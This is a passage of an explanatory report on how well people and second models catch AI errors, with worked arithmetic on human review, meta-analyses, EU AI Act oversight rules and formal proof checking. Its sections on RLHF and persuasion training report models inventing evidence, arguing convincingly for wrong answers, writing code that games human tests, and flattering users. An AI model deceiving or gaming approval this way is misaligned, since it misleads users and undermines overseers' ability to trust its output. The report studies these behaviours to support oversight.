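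The 16 participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. But the researchers had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors people found, so the ratings show only that users liked the tool. On 13 annotated solutions, it flagged about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only about 31% of its flags were correct. Users must dismiss about two false alarms for every real error it flags. The designers accept this because a missed error could force a reader to recheck the entire solution. But users who accept the flags without checking them are deferring to the tool instead of to the program that wrote the solution.

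### Criticism and debate by a second model

A second model can look for errors in the first one's answer, or argue against it while a person judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some verified evidence. The same year, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

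In the debates, one side always had the right answer, but when an ordinary user compares two models, both may make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each right on 80 questions out of 100, and a user checks the answer whenever the models disagree. The table compares a case in which the models' errors are independent with one in which the second model repeats 12 of the first model's 20 errors. It assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

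| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the second model disputes | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right answers that the second model disputes | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Chance that an answer is right if both models agree | 94% | 86% |

With shared errors, agreement raises the chance of being right from 80% to only 86%, though it may feel like independent confirmation.

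There are signs that models share errors. All three of the stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tested got the film question about Monica's vehicle wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted another AI source were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not clearly more accurate when it was wrong. This is consistent with other models confirming right answers but often repeating wrong ones. However, the result is only a correlation, and the questions were ones that confuse chatbots in general, so models may share fewer errors on other questions. Asking the second model without showing it the first answer at least keeps that answer from influencing it.

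### Ten minutes and a hard question

Suppose a homeowner owes $200,000 on a mortgage with 20 years left at 6% interest and plans to sell in 18 months. A lender offers a new loan at 5% for a $4,000 fee. A chatbot recommends switching because the monthly payment would fall by $359, which would recover the fee in about 11 months.

Before reading the reply, the homeowner takes two minutes to make a rough estimate. One percentage point of $200,000 is $2,000 a year, so recovering the fee should take about two years. There is moderate evidence that answering first helps people catch errors, but only weak evidence that it improves their decisions overall. It is worth two minutes here because the homeowner can make a sensible estimate, but they might skip it on a question about tax law.

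The estimate conflicts with the reply, so they spend three minutes asking for the length, rate and monthly payment of both loans, side by side. The maze experiments support asking for working that is easy to check. The comparison shows that the new loan runs for 30 years, not 20, and that about two-thirds of the fall in the payment comes from spreading the debt over a longer period. The lower rate would save a little under $3,000 in interest over 18 months, which is less than the fee.

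They use another three minutes to enter both loans in a mortgage calculator and compare the interest paid by the date of sale. The case for this step rests mainly on arithmetic, because a reliable outside source gives a user who doubts the AI's answer the right one, whether or not the doubt was justified. There is less support for a general web search, given the results of *The Decision to Verify*, and it might turn up the same 11-month reasoning on a lender's website.

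A second model is the last check to try, if at all. Its answer might point out the longer loan, but agreement with the first answer would add little evidence, and nobody has shown that consulting a second model helps ordinary users catch this kind of error. ReasonDiag would be excessive for a calculation of a few lines. If the chatbot had hedged or declined to answer, the homeowner would have had a reason to use the calculator sooner, but a confident answer was no reason to skip the calculator.

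If the figures still conflict after ten minutes, the homeowner can keep the current loan for now and ask the lender or an independent adviser. Waiting does little harm when the offer will still be open next week. The film experiments suggest that suspending judgement is the step people are most likely to skip once they have an answer, and none of the aids tested here was designed to encourage it.

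## Whether a human reader is a safeguard

The homeowner with the mortgage checked an answer for their own benefit. When a hospital or employer has someone read a model's output before acting on it, that reader is also supposed to protect other people. The argument that this review makes the output safe has four premises.

1. The reader examines the output.
2. The reader can tell when it is wrong.
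3. When the reader can tell, they object.
4. The reader has something better to put in its place.

A human reader is a safeguard only if they check the answer, notice errors, speak up about them, and replace wrong answers with better ones, and each of these premises often fails. Most participants in the experiment with the fictional model Theta never opened a source, and catch rates across the experiments ranged from 15% to 92%. Users who notice an error may not mention it. When participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues overrode a model on exam-style questions, their own answers were right less often than the model answers they rejected.

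The homeowner can avoid the harm from a bad answer by ignoring it without telling anyone, but a reviewer who says nothing passes the answer on to somebody else.

All four premises also have to hold at once for the reader to correct an error. If each one held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the reader would correct only about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises also cover only wrong answers, and a reader will reject some right answers too.

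### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reader catches 20% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right answers, close to the rates in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment (20% and 7%). The reader then redoes each question whose answer they rejected and gets half of them right, sometimes by reaching the model's answer again.

The reader rejects 20 wrong answers and corrects 10 of them. They also reject 45 right answers and, on average, replace 22.5 of them with wrong ones. The number of right answers goes from 900 to 900 + 10 − 22.5 = 887.5, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 88.8%.

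If the model gets 300 questions wrong instead of 100, the same reader corrects 30 errors and spoils 17.5 right answers, which raises accuracy from 70% to about 71.3%. This reader has no net effect on accuracy when the model is wrong 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results if the reader sends rejected answers to an expert who is always right.

| Share of answers the model gets wrong | Accuracy without review | Reader replaces rejected answers | Expert replaces rejected answers |
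|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| 30% | 70.0% | 71.3% | 76.0% |

A reader who stays equally suspicious does more harm as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. In practice, readers would probably become less suspicious of a better model, so they would reject fewer of its right answers but also catch a smaller share of its errors.

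The expert makes review worthwhile even though the reader is no better at spotting errors. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reader sends the expert 65 answers, 20 of which are wrong. A random sample of 65 would contain only six or seven errors. A reader with a low catch rate can therefore still help decide which answers an expert should check.

Review can also be worthwhile when errors do much more harm than delays. Suppose rejecting an answer only means holding it back. In the 10% case, the reader stops 20 wrong answers and needlessly delays 45 right ones. Ignoring the reader's wages, review is then worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless delay. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, a wrong answer has to do about 25 times as much harm. Confirming a correct drug dose takes a pharmacist a few minutes, whereas a wrong dose can kill, so checking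 doses would easily be worthwhile in both cases.

In the 10% case, though, the reader misses 80 of the 100 errors, whatever happens to the rejected answers. The review may still be worth doing, but treating the reviewed answers as safe is a mistake. How serious a mistake depends on which errors the reader catches. Catching the worst fifth would prevent much more than a fifth of the harm, but catching only the most obvious fifth might prevent much less.

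### People and AI working together

Experiments that compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together can test whether the arithmetic holds in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

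People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses a gap in performance in standard deviations, which lets researchers average results from different tasks.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

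| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so a person who rejects the AI's verdict gives the opposite one. The fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% therefore means that, per 100 reviews, people overturned about four more right verdicts than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the rule for reasonable deference, under which a person who is weaker than the model improves accuracy by acting on their doubts only if those doubts are much more likely to arise when the model is wrong than when it is right.

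Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test. An organisation has to know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better, whereas the researchers could look at the results. Which of the two comes out ahead in a small experiment also depends partly on luck, and this biases the comparison slightly against the combination. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

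Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same team published an update that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures, and will add new studies as they appear. The first release contains 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35).

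The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, since only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. Excluding unusual experiments shrinks the figure to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the average combines speed, accuracy and creative quality. Still, in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, adding a person to a stronger AI tended to lower performance on the tasks researchers chose.

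In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no clear difference, but in the 2026 data, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This may be because they accepted more of its answers, not because they judged them better. In the experiment with Theta, explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and accepting more answers is enough to improve results when the AI performs better than the person.

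Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Pooling separate judgements also works. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. Their errors differed and partly cancelled out. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may lose some of that benefit, because the doctor can repeat the AI's mistake.

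### Human approval as a training signal

Human judgement also affects what models learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well.

Training a model on people's approval rewards persuasiveness if they approve answers they cannot check. Suppose raters approve 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, like the reader in the arithmetic above. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 15 percentage points. Making it more convincing can raise that chance by nearly as much, and may be easier when the model can't solve the question.

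People also tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, and training models on these preferences sometimes sacrifices truth for agreement, according to research by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known experiment on persuasive wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run tests. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models'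 accuracy. The table shows how often people caught wrong answers before and after training, on questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

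The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and it never gave the reward model the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not indicate when it had.

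Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased without a gain in accuracy. That pattern was also absent when they used the newer model with the cut stories, so the original result looks fragile. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two set-ups. The original study shows that its training produced models that misled people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

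Chandna and colleagues accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later studied that incentive in a more controlled setting. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the researchers rewarded it only for making the juror more confident of guilt.

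The models invented about one claim per case against a stubborn juror before training and more than six afterwards. They also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to sway the juror, but the reward did not depend on whether the models used those methods or invented claims.

The juror was another language model, so the experiment shows what this reward teaches a model to do but doesn't measure how many people would believe the model. The same juror model also counted the instances of invented evidence, which is another reason for caution about the exact numbers. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, some honest examples and penalties for misconduct. Penalizing invented evidence requires a person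 or program that can compare each claim with the record.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often when the models were wrong. Developers can do this where a reliable answer exists, as in arithmetic or code with thorough tests. For legal or medical advice, they are more likely to need human judgement, and many raters cannot check answers in those subjects.

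### Losing the skill to check

The engineering students who caught 92% of wrong solutions could probably have solved many of the problems themselves. If people stop practising because a model does the work, they may lose the knowledge they need to check its answers.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a May 2026 study, looked for such a loss in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to work with a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

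The relative time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% on unsupervised placement tests but did not change on supervised ones. If students had become faster at word problems, it should have fallen under supervision too.

To see what students remembered, the researchers looked at questions that the platform had assigned at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would have answered a question correctly before, about 53% would now. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 46% to just under 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help.

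The records do not show who used AI, so the causal claim depends on comparing the two kinds of problem. A randomised experiment cited in the paper supports that claim. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 pupils different kinds of access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Unrestricted access raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on later exams without AI by 17%.

Neither study measured how well students check a model's work, but lost knowledge makes the fourth premise less likely to hold even if people spot errors as well as before. In the earlier calculation, half of the reader's replacement answers were right, and review improved the results of any model that was wrong more than 20% of the time. If only 40% of the replacements were right, review would help only when the model was wrong more than about 27% of the time. The studies also do not cover experienced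 workers, and someone who learned a subject before using AI may keep more of the skill than a student who never acquired it.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

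Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may accept the output too readily. Such awareness does not ensure that they will catch errors. The teachers who rated videos knew that the AI could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for concentrating on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the employer usually decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

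The power to override helps with the third premise, since a reviewer who sees an error must be able to act on it. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it does not require anyone to measure that share. An organisation could measure it by mixing cases with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer stops, along with how many sound cases they reject. These counts would be better evidence of effective oversight than a record that somebody approved every case.

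The law is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 20% of false matches and their misses are independent, the pair stops 36%. If each also rejects 5% of true matches, the pair rejects nearly 10%. Losing those true matches may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest. But two people looking at the same pair of photographs will probably make some of the same mistakes, so they would stop fewer than 36% of false matches.

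As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the date moved mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Even then, Article 14 mostly won't cover an ordinary user who asks a chatbot about a rash or a mortgage, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

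### Checks that do not depend on persuasion

Some checks don't depend on how convincing an answer sounds, and the strictest of these are in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). In a long argument, a reader can easily miss a sign error, which is a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that the program Lean can check. Lean will reject a proof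 if a sign error makes a step invalid.

For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves or write the formal version. Even with a checked proof, somebody must confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. A slip in a definition can make a theorem trivially true, for instance if the definition describes a kind of number that does not exist. But reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof, and a reader who only has to do that is much more likely to do it well.

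A valid proof can also have other faults. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports mathematicians' complaints that papers OpenAI had released before the October manuscripts did not meet the field's academic standards. Lean can't settle such complaints because it checks only the logic.

Few everyday questions have a formal proof, but many have parts that a person can test without judging how plausible the answer sounds.

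| Question | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much interest will this loan cost? | Enter the terms in a loan calculator | Whether the terms match the contract |
| Does this program work? | Run it on cases with known results | Cases that nobody tried |
| Does the report contain this quotation? | Search the report | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
| Do these train times allow a connection? | Look at the operator's timetable | Delays on the day |
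| Would this contract clause hold up in court? | Look up the laws and cases the model cites | How a judge would apply them |
| What is causing this rash? | No reliable one at home | The diagnosis itself |
| Should I take this job? | Add up the pay and travel costs | Whether the work will suit the person |

A check on an answer has to be independent of whatever produced the answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one faulty program passed all the tests that its human evaluators wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the original collection. Tests written by the model that produced the answer may miss the case it overlooked, and a second model's approval can't replace an independent check, because the second model may make the same mistakes.

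Looking up the cases cited for the contract clause can expose an invented one, but the advice may still be unsound if the cases are real. A clinician needs to examine the rash. For both questions, the useful decision is often whether to consult an expert, which the user can make without first judging whether the model's explanation is convincing.
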